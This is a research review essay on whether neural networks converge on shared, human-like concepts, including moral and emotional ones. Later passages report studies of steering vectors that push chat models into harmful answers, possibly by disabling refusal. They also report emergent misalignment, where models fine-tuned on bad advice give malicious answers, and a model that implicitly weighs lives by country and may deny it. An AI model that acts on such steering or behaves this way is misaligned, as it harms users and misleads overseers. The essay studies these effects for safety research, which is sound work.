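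A model's answers can be more human-like than its internal activity. For Qwen2-VL, a smaller model that accepts images, similarities based on its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but similarities based on its internal vectors correlated at only 0.42. These vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, so later layers may be closer to the human pattern. For the text model Llama 3.1, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for vectors.

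Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared a network with people on individual dimensions as well as overall. They derived 20 million odd-one-out choices from the activity of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, and fitted dimensions to those choices. The network's overall similarity to people was 0.55. The best-matched pairs of network and human dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but most pairs matched less well.

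The human dimensions mostly concerned what an object is or is for, while more of the network's dimensions concerned how it looks. Even dimensions that seemed to match differed on particular pictures. The network's "animal" dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh, so the label "animal" would be right for most pictures but wrong for these. Mahner and colleagues also found many triplets where the person and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

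Text models provide similar evidence, but with the opposite bias. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived concepts from Llama 3 70B and used them to predict people's odd-one-out choices. Accuracy stayed below the noise ceiling of about 68%, which is how well people's choices predict one another's, and the concepts diverged from human judgements on visual features. Both biases fit the theorem, because texts often leave out colours that a photograph shows in many places.

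### Ratings of words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison from objects to about 4,442 words, including abstract ones such as "justice". People had rated the words on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how exciting or how easy to imagine something is, were not about a specific bodily experience. Six were about the senses, and five were about actions with parts of the body. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated the same words.

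The researchers then asked whether each model resembled individual people less than people resembled one another. They made 72 comparisons, one for each of the four models on each of the 18 scales.

| Type of scale | Comparisons | No detectable shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or action | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Actions | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the senses and actions. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and they improved on their text-only predecessors most on scales related to vision. The degree to which a scale was visual explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of images, but a general increase in ability would not obviously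 favour the visual scales.

The instructions asked the models how exciting "human beings think each word is", so a model could score well by predicting what people say about flowers, even if it represents flowers themselves quite differently. Xu and colleagues checked the models against other sets of human ratings and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the scores depend on one questionnaire. Researchers would have to look at a model's internal activity to find out whether it uses the same variable when it reasons about flowers.

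## Could shared data, architecture or selection explain the convergence?

If networks and brains represent things similarly because they model the same world, their similarity is evidence about latent variables in that world. But most of these networks learned from overlapping collections of text and photographs, and many have similar designs and training objectives. Any of these shared features could produce similarity on its own, so we need to compare what each explanation predicts.

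### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why better networks should become more similar.

1. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit a hundred tasks than ten. General-purpose models therefore have fewer solutions available.

2. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Two large networks are then more likely to find the same one.

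3. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training favours simple fits. Huh and colleagues think this preference gets stronger with size.

The third reason has some independent support in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, where pressure towards small weights made representations similar.

All three reasons explain why the range of solutions would shrink, but none implies that the remaining solution describes the world rather than the training data. If every network has to predict the same web pages, the same pressures would push them all towards the best representation of those pages. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that do many tasks, because a system with one narrow task, such as keeping a car in its lane, can rely on shortcuts.

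### The mutual-information kernel

Huh and colleagues also derive what one kind of network would converge on. They model the world as a sequence of separate events, and treat a photograph or a caption as an observation of one event. A contrastive learner learns to distinguish nearby pairs of observations, which come from events close together in time, from pairs drawn at random. It scores a pair of observations a and b by the dot product of their representations, f(a)·f(b). Let P(a,b) be the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, and P(a) the overall probability of a.

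1. The larger the ratio P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b)), the more likely it is that a and b are a nearby pair. The logarithm of this ratio is their pointwise mutual information, PMI(a,b), which is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

2. The learner does best when f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a,b) + c(a), where c(a) does not depend on b.

3. Swapping a and b changes neither the dot product nor the PMI, so c must be the same for every observation.

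4. Suppose each event produces exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share a photograph or a caption. Two photographs then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so both pairs have the same PMI.

A vision model and a language model trained this way would have the same kernel, or table of dot products, apart from a constant. The derivation also requires that dot products can reproduce the PMI table, which Huh and colleagues show is possible if the world is smooth enough.

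The fourth step fails when two events share a caption. Suppose that bats (the animals), caves, cricket bats and balls are equally common, and that the animals usually appear near caves and cricket bats near balls. Each ordered pair of usual partners, such as the animal and then a cave, has probability 0.16, and every other ordered pair has probability 0.03. In photographs, the animal has a PMI of 1.36 bits with caves and −1.06 bits with balls. In one-word captions, "bat" has a PMI of 0.60 bits with both. A language model can often use the surrounding words to tell the two meanings apart, but context cannot supply a colour that a caption never mentions.

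The derivation ends with a statistic about which observations occur together. Its first three steps work for almost any table of co-occurrences, so two contrastive learners with the same data would converge even if the data contained no natural latent. The fourth step assumes that a natural latent exists. If a photograph and its caption each determine the event, and the event determines both of them, then the event is redundant over the two and mediates between them, so it is a natural latent. The derivation therefore can't be evidence that natural latents exist.

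Real observations may still come close enough for the result to matter. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near one another in small photographs, and compared this arrangement with those from language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive differences between colours. However, people design cameras to suit human colour vision, and colour words depend on it too, so human vision is an obvious source of this agreement.

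*An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self Supervised Learning Research* (2025) argues that identifiability theory can also explain convergence between other networks that learn without labels, but acknowledges that the theory can't yet explain why such training succeeds in practice.

### From shared statistics to one reality

Huh and colleagues compare training data to the shadows in Plato's cave and suggest that networks are recovering the world outside it. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the evidence of convergence but objects that this interpretation does not follow from the mathematics, which only compares relations between representations. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, it proposes that networks converge on the way people currently use words and images. The endpoint would then change as people's practices change.

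Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal state might become active when a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses and always be right. Finding the same state in a second network would not help us decide. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the system uses the state for, which similarity scores do not measure. They conclude that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

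Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, also accept that the shared structure exists. But they point out that the word for "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, including the words for "serpent" and "monster", even though dragons do not exist. They reject the assumption that every text corresponds to one event in the world, because much writing does not report observations. They add that the three pressures explain why shared structure would grow, but not why it exists at all.

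These objections weaken the claim about one underlying reality more than the case for natural latents. The natural latents theorem only needs observables, which could be the two halves of a fantasy novel. Whether the novel has a dragon in it may be redundant over those halves even though dragons don't exist. Huh and colleagues also allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. On that reading, their claim is about the data distribution, and much of the dispute is over whether to call that distribution reality.

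### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if networks had less in common.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Structure in the world | Similarity persists between networks with different data, sensors, designs and objectives |
| Overlapping training data | Similarity falls as the training sets share fewer items |
| Human selection of what to photograph and write about | Similarity survives separate training sets but falls when nobody chose what to record |
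| Training on other models' output | A model is unusually similar to the model it learned from |
| Shared architecture | Untrained networks are already similar, and different designs stay different after learning from the same data |
| Shared objective | Networks that learned different tasks from the same data differ |
| Researchers' choice of designs | Published models are more similar than networks with randomly chosen designs |

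Training sets often overlap. GPT, Llama and PaLM, for example, all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and from Wikipedia and books (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*).

Removing duplicates would not remove human selection. Two photographers who have never met will both tend to center a dog in the frame and ignore the pavement. *An Ontology of Representations*, a LessWrong essay, extends this point to scientific data. People chose the resolution of satellite images and the regions worth photographing, and medical scans reflect the categories that doctors use. Adding more such datasets broadens the sample, but human instruments and choices still shape all of the data.

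Training one model on another's output, often called distillation, is a deliberate way to pass on what the first model learned. Models can also be trained on such output by accident, through text or other data collected from the web. Researchers' choices could also make models more alike without any exchange of data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems, and that designs suited to existing computer chips are more likely to succeed. The experiments below mostly test data, objectives and architecture, so these explanations remain largely untested.

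### Changing the data and the task

Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of small networks of the same design and varied how many training items each pair shared, from none to all. The networks were image classifiers, language models and a network that reconstructs images. CKA similarity between paired networks generally rose with the overlap, both on new items like those in training and on unfamiliar datasets, though the image-reconstruction results included exceptions. Differences in width could not have produced the trend, because both networks in a pair had the same width.

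Even when the two networks shared no training examples, their examples came from the same collection, such as CIFAR-10, and had the same classes. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of training on identical examples, but not the effect of people having chosen similar ones.

To isolate the effect of the task, Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same images, each containing a coloured digit and a geometric shape, and changed only the labels. In one condition, one network predicted the shape and the other the digit. In the next, each predicted two properties, one of which they shared. In the last, both predicted the shape, digit and colour. CKA rose as the tasks became more alike. Every image showed all three properties, so training on data that contained the same variables did not by itself make the networks equally similar across conditions. This fits the theorem,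 whose guarantee covers only the observables that a network predicts.

The mutual information between the amount of overlap and CKA was 0.360 for data alone, 0.566 for tasks alone, and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures don't show that tasks matter more than data, because they measure how predictably CKA changes with overlap, not by how much, and the result for tasks alone comes from a different dataset.

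The training objective also affects how similar larger vision models are to one another. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) measured the similarity of every pair among 64 vision models on 23 sets of images, then tested whether the pairs that were most similar on one set were also the most similar on another. The correlation between two sets averaged 0.76 and depended mainly on the training objective, much less on architecture or size. Models that learned from unlabelled images had the most consistent pattern of similarities, while those that learned from images with captions were the most similar to one another.

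This comparison cannot fully separate the effects of training objectives from those of training data. Only the models that learned from captions used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled dataset, was a classifier. The result also concerns consistency between datasets, so it does not measure how much similarity the objective causes.

Ciernik and colleagues also found a result that is harder to reconcile with a single endpoint. On photographs of closely related things, such as different flowers, models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations, but on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object and scene, many pairs of accurate models had quite different ones. A varied picture offers several clues to the right label, and different models may use different ones.

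### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models depend less on photographs and captions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that handle molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of characters recording its atoms and bonds, while others receive the positions of its atoms in space. The comparison also included three general language models.

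On small molecules, the string models and the 3D models were more similar to each other than the best pairs of language and vision models in the study by Huh and colleagues. Some of the string and 3D models had little else in common. Molformer learned from strings in two databases of molecules, while the Orb models learned from simulated 3D structures of materials, so overlapping training items probably don't explain their similarity.

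This result is easier to understand because the test molecules are small and close to their most stable shapes, so the bonds nearly determine the positions of the atoms. The string and the 3D structure then contain almost the same information, and many variables can be recovered from either one. The shared variables may be simple, such as which elements a molecule contains.

Edamadaka and colleagues also found convergence among models that predict the energy of a material. Models with smaller errors were more similar to the most accurate one. Training data may explain part of this trend. The most accurate model was trained on the same kind of materials as the test set, and training on those materials should make other models more accurate on the test set and may also make them more similar to the best model. But the trend also appeared within families of models, whose members differed less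 in design and training data.

On familiar materials, models with different architectures but the same training set were more similar than models with the same architecture but different training sets. On larger molecules, unlike those most of the models had been trained on, the models clustered by architecture instead. Nearly all of them performed poorly, and their representations contained nearly the same limited information.

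Overall similarity was higher on these unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials, but similarity between close neighbours was lower. High overall similarity can therefore mean that the models have all lost the same information. A researcher who compared only the scores could mistake this for shared information about the world.

Even the familiar cases don't test the models directly against nature, because most of the 3D models learned from energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics. If the approximation makes a systematic error, models that predict its results well should all learn that error.

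### Models that predict what happens next

A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models become more similar when they learn to predict the same changes. They froze several vision networks and trained a separate predictor on the output of each. The predictors shared a basic design and learned five simulated tasks, including moving through a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope.

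Each predictor's similarity to a well-performing one based on a small DINOv2 network was measured using mutual kNN. For most tasks, predictors based on two other transformer networks, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to it during training. The predictor based on ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed least similar.

Early in training, the predictors were usually less similar to one another than the vision networks were. Their similarity then often rose again, though not steadily with longer training, so they did not simply inherit it from the vision networks. Learning a common task can therefore make networks more similar, but these predictors also shared a design and training data.

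The ResNet result suggests that architecture limits convergence, but ResNet also led to worse planning on most tasks. On the pushing task, its predictor succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the DINOv2 reference. Poor performance can't be the whole explanation for ResNet's low similarity, though, because its predictor was still the least similar in the maze, where it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than those based on three larger DINOv2 networks (72% to 74%).

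Li, Ma and colleagues also stitched the first half of one predictor to the second half of another. The DINOv2-to-SigLIP predictor succeeded 90% of the time in the maze and 62% of the time in a harder task with a wall. The MAE-to-DINOv2 predictor succeeded 74% and 2% of the time, respectively. The models probably share enough to solve the maze, but not everything the harder task requires.

### Language models before and after training

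In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main results are averages over the 91 pairs among 14 of the models.

| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 0.864 |
| Trained networks | 0.612 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |

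They use "the decision" to mean the first layer from which a probe can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. They conclude that language models share a way of encoding inputs, largely because of their common architecture, but not a way of reasoning.

Usama and Chang used the plain formula for CKA and report no correction for width. They mention the problem and say that centring the activity and checking nearest neighbours reduces it. Centring cannot remove it, because the chance level derived earlier already assumes centred activity. The models' layers are roughly 1,500 to 5,100 neurons wide, so with 800 questions, unrelated layers with white features would score between about 0.66 and 0.86. The later layers scored only 0.274, so the true chance level must often be much lower, but we don't know what it is without the calibration Gröger and colleagues proposed.

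Untrained networks were more similar than trained ones by CKA, and they also shared more nearest neighbours (59% against 44%). The chance level of the nearest-neighbour measure is around 1% at any width, so the higher similarity of untrained networks seems real.

Shared architecture can produce this similarity without any learning. An untrained transformer mixes the words of a question roughly evenly, and its random vectors for different words are nearly unrelated, so questions with many words in common will probably get similar representations in any such network. Training may make the representations depend on meaning instead of wording, in which case the overall score could fall even as the networks came to share more concepts. A lower score after training therefore wouldn't show that training removes shared concepts.

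The gap between earlier and later layers is less well supported, because Usama and Chang report it only in CKA. They also give a CKA of 0.917 for "deep" layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision. A real gap would be unsurprising, since later layers prepare an answer and the models often gave different answers. The softmax theorem implies that even models with identical predictions can have a low CKA in their last layers.

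Usama and Chang also found that models were more similar on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). But in mathematics the difference was reversed, and the average difference within the four subjects was only about 0.02. Part of the overall gap may therefore exist because the hard questions had a different mix of subjects from the easy ones.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, only about 3 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the directions the probe relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the questions tested. This is weak evidence that the models share a variable for correctness, and we can infer little from it about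 whether they share concepts such as "dog".

### Why natural latents could still be there

Shared data and natural latents can both help explain convergence. Suppose two networks become similar because they learned from the same million photographs. The photographs may have had this effect because many parts of each picture indicate whether it shows a dog. The shared data would then have caused the similarity partly through a natural latent in the data.

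The same is true of architecture and objectives. An architecture may be popular because it finds redundant variables efficiently, and an objective may make networks similar by requiring them to predict observables that share a latent variable. If so, a network with a different architecture might need more data to find the same variable, but any sufficiently good predictor would still have to encode it.

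Shared data, architecture and selection weaken the inference from similarity, because they make similarity more likely even if there is no natural latent. They also affect which observables a latent belongs to. The main subject of a deliberate photograph may be redundant over many patches because the photographer centred it and focused on it, whereas frames from a camera left running on a street corner may have no main subject. A latent can therefore be natural over human photographs without being natural over everything a camera could record.

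### An experiment to separate the explanations

The molecular models come close to a comparison with separate data and different inputs, though chemists chose the molecules. The DINOv3 networks trained on satellite and cell images also came to match the brain better during training. Their training images were very different, but they shared a design and an objective. A better experiment would remove all the shared causes at once and then restore them one at a time.

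1. Researchers put cameras and radar sensors in many places and record on a fixed schedule, so that nobody chooses the moments or writes captions.

2. They train one network on camera recordings from half of the places and another on radar recordings from the other half. No existing model supplies starting weights, labels or data.

3. They repeat this with different architectures and objectives, including designs drawn at random from a wide range and not only those that have succeeded before.

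4. They test the networks on simultaneous camera and radar recordings from new places. They calibrate the scores by shifting one recording in time against the other, and run the same test on untrained networks.

5. They restore one shared factor at a time, such as the same training places, moments chosen by people, the same architecture or the same objective, and measure how much similarity rises.

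If networks with nothing else in common became more similar as they learned, structure in the recorded world would be the most plausible cause. If similarity appeared only after people chose the moments, selection would explain it better. To test for a natural latent, researchers would still have to choose a candidate, such as whether a lorry is passing, and measure its redundancy and mediation errors over the two recordings.

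People would still have designed both sensors. A camera and a radar both detect things that are metres across and move over seconds, so we could not infer from agreement between them what a system would learn from observations at a very different scale.

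## Does convergence reach the concepts that human values depend on?

The argument for shared concepts depends on convergence extending to value-relevant concepts, the ones that people's preferences and moral judgements are about, such as harm, consent, suffering and fairness. Nearly all the evidence so far is about things that people can photograph or easily describe, such as dogs, cars and molecules. Value-relevant facts can be harder to observe. For example, a camera and a radar could both reveal whether a lorry is passing, but neither would reveal whether someone had threatened the driver.

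### Encoding, sharing and acting

Discussions of this question often run together three claims:

1. A model encodes the concept, so someone could read it from the model's internal activity.
2. The model's concept is the same as that of other models, or of people, up to relabelling.
3. The model acts on the concept.

A model could encode whether a story involves cruelty but set the threshold for cruelty where few readers would. It could also agree with readers about every case and still help a user to be cruel. The theorem about natural latents concerns only whether agents encode and share a variable, so it implies nothing about what they do with it.

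We can't determine which claim is true from a model's verdicts alone. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests of moral competence mainly check whether models match human judgements. A model could match them by detecting phrases that usually accompany bad behaviour, so we also need evidence from inside the model.

### Moral concepts inside language models

Much of the evidence on encoding uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models, trained only to predict text, and seven versions trained further to follow instructions. For each foundation, they computed a direction in a model's activity by taking its average over short scenarios involving that foundation and subtracting its average over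 contrasting scenarios. They then checked whether the model's activity lay further along that direction for Reddit posts that people had labelled with the foundation than for posts about ordinary social conventions.

The labelled posts did so for all five foundations in all seven base models, but the separation was sometimes slight. The lowest reported AUC, even at the layer that separated the posts best, was 0.55. This means a labelled post would score higher than a baseline post 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The direction pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 4% in the instruction-trained version. The base models therefore encode some information about each foundation, but a single direction may capture little of it.

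Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied how the five moral foundations and a sixth, liberty, relate to one another. The study trained probes to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones in three models from one laboratory. The probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore seem to represent something common to all the foundations, as well as something specific to each.

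Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should group together, apart from loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this grouping, but the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10. The most consistent pairing, care with sanctity, crossed the predicted groups. Each probe learned from only 32 pairs of sentences. An AI model wrote these pairs from human examples, so some of the structure the probes found may reflect how that model writes about morality.

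The main evidence that models don't organise moral concepts as people do comes from *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), which compared 23 models with people's graded judgements about ten kinds of virtue and vice. The models' representations of opposed moral categories overlapped. People judge some acts to be better examples of a category than others, and the models only modestly preserved this ordering.

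This result and the findings of Yu and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A story about a cruel nurse and a story about a kind one share a hospital, a patient and an injury, so their representations may be close overall even if one direction separates them, as in the day-or-night example. The overlap is therefore better evidence that models organise moral concepts differently from people than that they fail to encode them.

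### Can one model's concept of harm work in another?

Finding "care" in 14 models doesn't show that they all have the same concept of care. One test is to take a direction from one model and use it in another. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activity while it writes, to push its output towards some concept. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, moved steering vectors for 11 concepts between three chat models. To move a vector between two models, they ran the same texts through both and fitted a linear map from the first model's activity to the second's by least squares.

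The table shows the share of harmful answers after steering with the harm vector. Cells with two numbers give one for each possible source model.

| Model receiving the vector | No steering | Its own vector | Transferred, map fitted on texts about harm | Transferred, map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 0% | 96% | 96%, 96% | 94%, 36% |
| Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 90%, 88% | 42%, 32% |
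| Llama3.1 | 4% | 100% | 96%, 98% | 38%, 64% |

Maps fitted on texts about harm succeed, but this is less surprising than it looks. Let sᵢ and tᵢ be the two models' activity for text i.

1. The first model's steering vector is a weighted sum of its activity for the example texts, v = Σ cᵢsᵢ, with positive weights for some texts and negative weights for others.

2. Because the map is linear, the transferred vector is vT = Σ cᵢ(sᵢT).

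3. If T fits these texts well, each sᵢT is close to tᵢ. The transferred vector is then close to Σ cᵢtᵢ, which is a steering vector made from the second model's own activity.

With fewer texts than dimensions, a map can usually fit the texts exactly even if the models share nothing. The last column is therefore the better test, because the map had to work for a concept it was not fitted on. The average share of harmful answers there was 51%, compared with 94% when the map was fitted on harm. But 51% is still far above the 0% to 4% without steering, so the steering does partly transfer between models.

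The transferred vector may not represent the concept of harm, because these chat models normally refuse harmful requests, and a vector that simply switched off refusal would produce the same result. The fairness measure is weaker still. It counts how often words such as "women" and "female" appear in the output, so a successful transfer on that measure is little evidence that two models agree on what is fair.

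Two other studies found similar transfers. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors, including one for toxicity, between models within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. This worked when the spaces that the models use to choose their next word had similar orientations. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, mapped safety vectors from language models into image and video generators, where the vectors remained effective. They fitted the maps only on harmless data, so the maps were not fitted to the concept under test. However, such generators usually process prompts through a text encoder, so this is not a clean comparison between text and vision.

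### Do more capable models want the same things?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) compared models' preferences instead of their concepts. It asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. It then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ² for each model, chosen to fit

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

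where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models had more similar utilities, a pattern the paper calls "utility convergence". It suggests overlapping training data as the likely cause.

Noise may explain part of the trend. Smaller models were less decisive and more often had circular preferences, so their measured utilities were probably less reliable. If two small models had identical underlying preferences, but half of the variance in each one's measured utilities was noise, their measured utilities would correlate at only 0.5. The correlation would rise as the noise fell, even if the preferences stayed the same.

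Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. The paper found that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The model may deny ranking people by country when asked directly. It presumably has an adequate concept of a human life, so the problem lies in how it weighs lives. Even perfect convergence on the concepts that values are about would not determine those weights.

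### The optimistic reading of beauty

*Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) argues that convergence reaches one human value, beauty, and that beauty therefore has an objective basis. The study compared the vision model DINOv2 with several other image models on photographs that people had rated for beauty. It used mutual kNN, which measures how often two models place the same images near each other. The overlap was greater for photographs rated beautiful than for those rated ugly or middling.

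Rusnak tested several other explanations. Beautiful images were no closer than ugly ones to the training photographs in ImageNet, so the models were probably not just more familiar with the beautiful ones. The result also held for a model trained almost entirely on Chinese data, and for a set that included mostly Asian artworks rated by people from China. The difference remained when Rusnak kept only one image for each class that an image classifier predicted, in case the beautiful images covered fewer subjects.

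The measurement shows how closely models agree on beautiful images, which doesn't establish that they share a concept of beauty. Two models could both represent two photographs of lakes as similar without either encoding whether the photographs are beautiful. People may rate photographs higher when the subject is sharp and well framed, and those qualities could also make it easier for models to agree on what a photograph shows. Testing for a shared concept would require training a probe for beauty on one model and applying it to a second through a map fitted on other images.

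In Rusnak's view, physical order gives beauty a real basis, and people bring out that order when they decide what to photograph, paint or share. Because human selection is part of the explanation, the result is weak evidence about what a system trained on unselected data would learn.

### Emotions across models and languages

Emotions are a better-studied case, and many moral judgements depend on them. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that six Gemma 2 models represent 171 emotions in closely similar arrangements. Between seven and eight of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same family of emotions. The direction along which the emotions varied most accounted for 27% to 32% of the variance in the Gemma models and about 27% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But two models can have the same percentage and still arrange the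 emotions differently, and the six Gemma models come from one developer.

These arrangements also resemble people's. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a statistically significant match with human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used features from sparse autoencoders to predict people's ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features that appeared in both languages' emotion vocabularies predicted the ratings about as well as all the features did. Predictors trained on one language also worked in the other, though less accurately.

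In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) compared emotion words in English, Spanish, French and Mandarin within three models. They linked words by how similar their representations were and used an algorithm to group them. After they removed the general tendency of words in the same language to cluster, 61% to 81% of translation pairs fell in the same group, compared with 16% to 21% by chance. They counted two words as translations if the model itself translated both into the same English word, which may somewhat overstate the agreement.

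The English and Spanish words for "frustrated" are an exception. In all three models, "angry" was among the five nearest neighbours of "frustrated". The nearest neighbours of the Spanish "frustrado" were mostly words for discouraged, distressed or desperate. Earlier research found the same difference in how people use these words, so the models probably match speakers of each language. There may therefore be no single concept of frustration for the models and speakers of both languages to converge on.

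The models were also somewhat centred on English. For French and Spanish words, but not Mandarin ones, probes recovered the valence of the English translation more easily than the word's valence in its own language.

### Moral judgements in people and models

A few studies compare moral representations in models with brain activity. *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* used RSA to compare several mid-sized models with brain recordings. The models' middle layers best matched the posterior cingulate cortex, and the same layers predicted how wrong people judged actions to be. The earlier *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* used brain scans of people making moral judgements, and larger models generally had higher brain scores. Simple features of the sentences could account for much of these matches, as in other language comparisons.

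People's brains also respond differently to these concepts. *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation* found a distinct pattern of brain activity for each moral foundation, but the responses also depended on whether a person was liberal or conservative. If people's political views change how their brains respond to loyalty or authority, "the human concept" of either may be an average that fits few individuals.

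*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and language models' judgements of 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum. Many users had judged the behaviour in each dilemma, and ten models each judged it repeatedly. For the best single models, the share of answers that found the behaviour acceptable differed from the share of people who did by 0.25 on average. Models matched people well when at least 90% of people agreed, but the difference rose to about 0.34 in the most divisive cases.

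Part of this rise is arithmetic, since a model that always gave the majority's verdict would differ from people by 0.05 when 95% of them agreed and by 0.45 when 55% agreed. A large difference on a divisive case may therefore mean only that the model keeps giving one opinion while the public is split. The reasons the models gave are harder to explain this way. The models' ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with only 35% for people's ten most common.

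This experiment used only the models' answers, so it tested whether their judgments match people's. A model might encode a much wider range of values than appears in its answers.

### From having a concept to acting on it

Researchers test whether a concept affects a model's behaviour by changing it inside the model. Yu and colleagues added the direction for a moral foundation to a model's activity. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire changed roughly in proportion to the amount added. Wu and colleagues had two models write sentences based on 400 neutral words, and stronger steering towards an emotion made the sentences express more of it. These directions therefore influence what models write, but agreeing with a questionnaire item about care is very different from acting with care.

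In *Utility Engineering*, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. A model's measured preferences therefore predict its decisions imperfectly, even when the choices are hypothetical.

Research on misconduct gives stronger causal evidence. Models that learn to give harmful advice in one field may start giving malicious answers in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Haseeb and Tahir (2026), Soligo and colleagues found similar directions of activity behind this behaviour in separately trained models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir also looked for shared parts. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports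 recommendations. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the units that carry information between words, by how strongly each pushed the model towards misaligned activity.

Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

| Training topic | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
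|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the behaviour, although the test used only nine prompts. But all three copies began as the same network, so they could have inherited the shared heads. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activity on the test questions before the harmful training could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards, which also points towards inheritance. None of this shows that networks trained separately from the start would share a variable for misconduct.

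A model's behavior can also change without much change in its concepts. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, a standard method that trains models on preferred and rejected answers quickly taught them the intended moral responses but left the similarities between their representations of moral situations largely unchanged. An engineer who found a good concept of harm inside a model would therefore still have to make the model use it.

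### Why convergence might extend to values

Wentworth's argument from word learning also applies to value-relevant words. Someone who hears a new word for a kind of mistreatment, such as "gaslighting", can usually apply it after a few examples.

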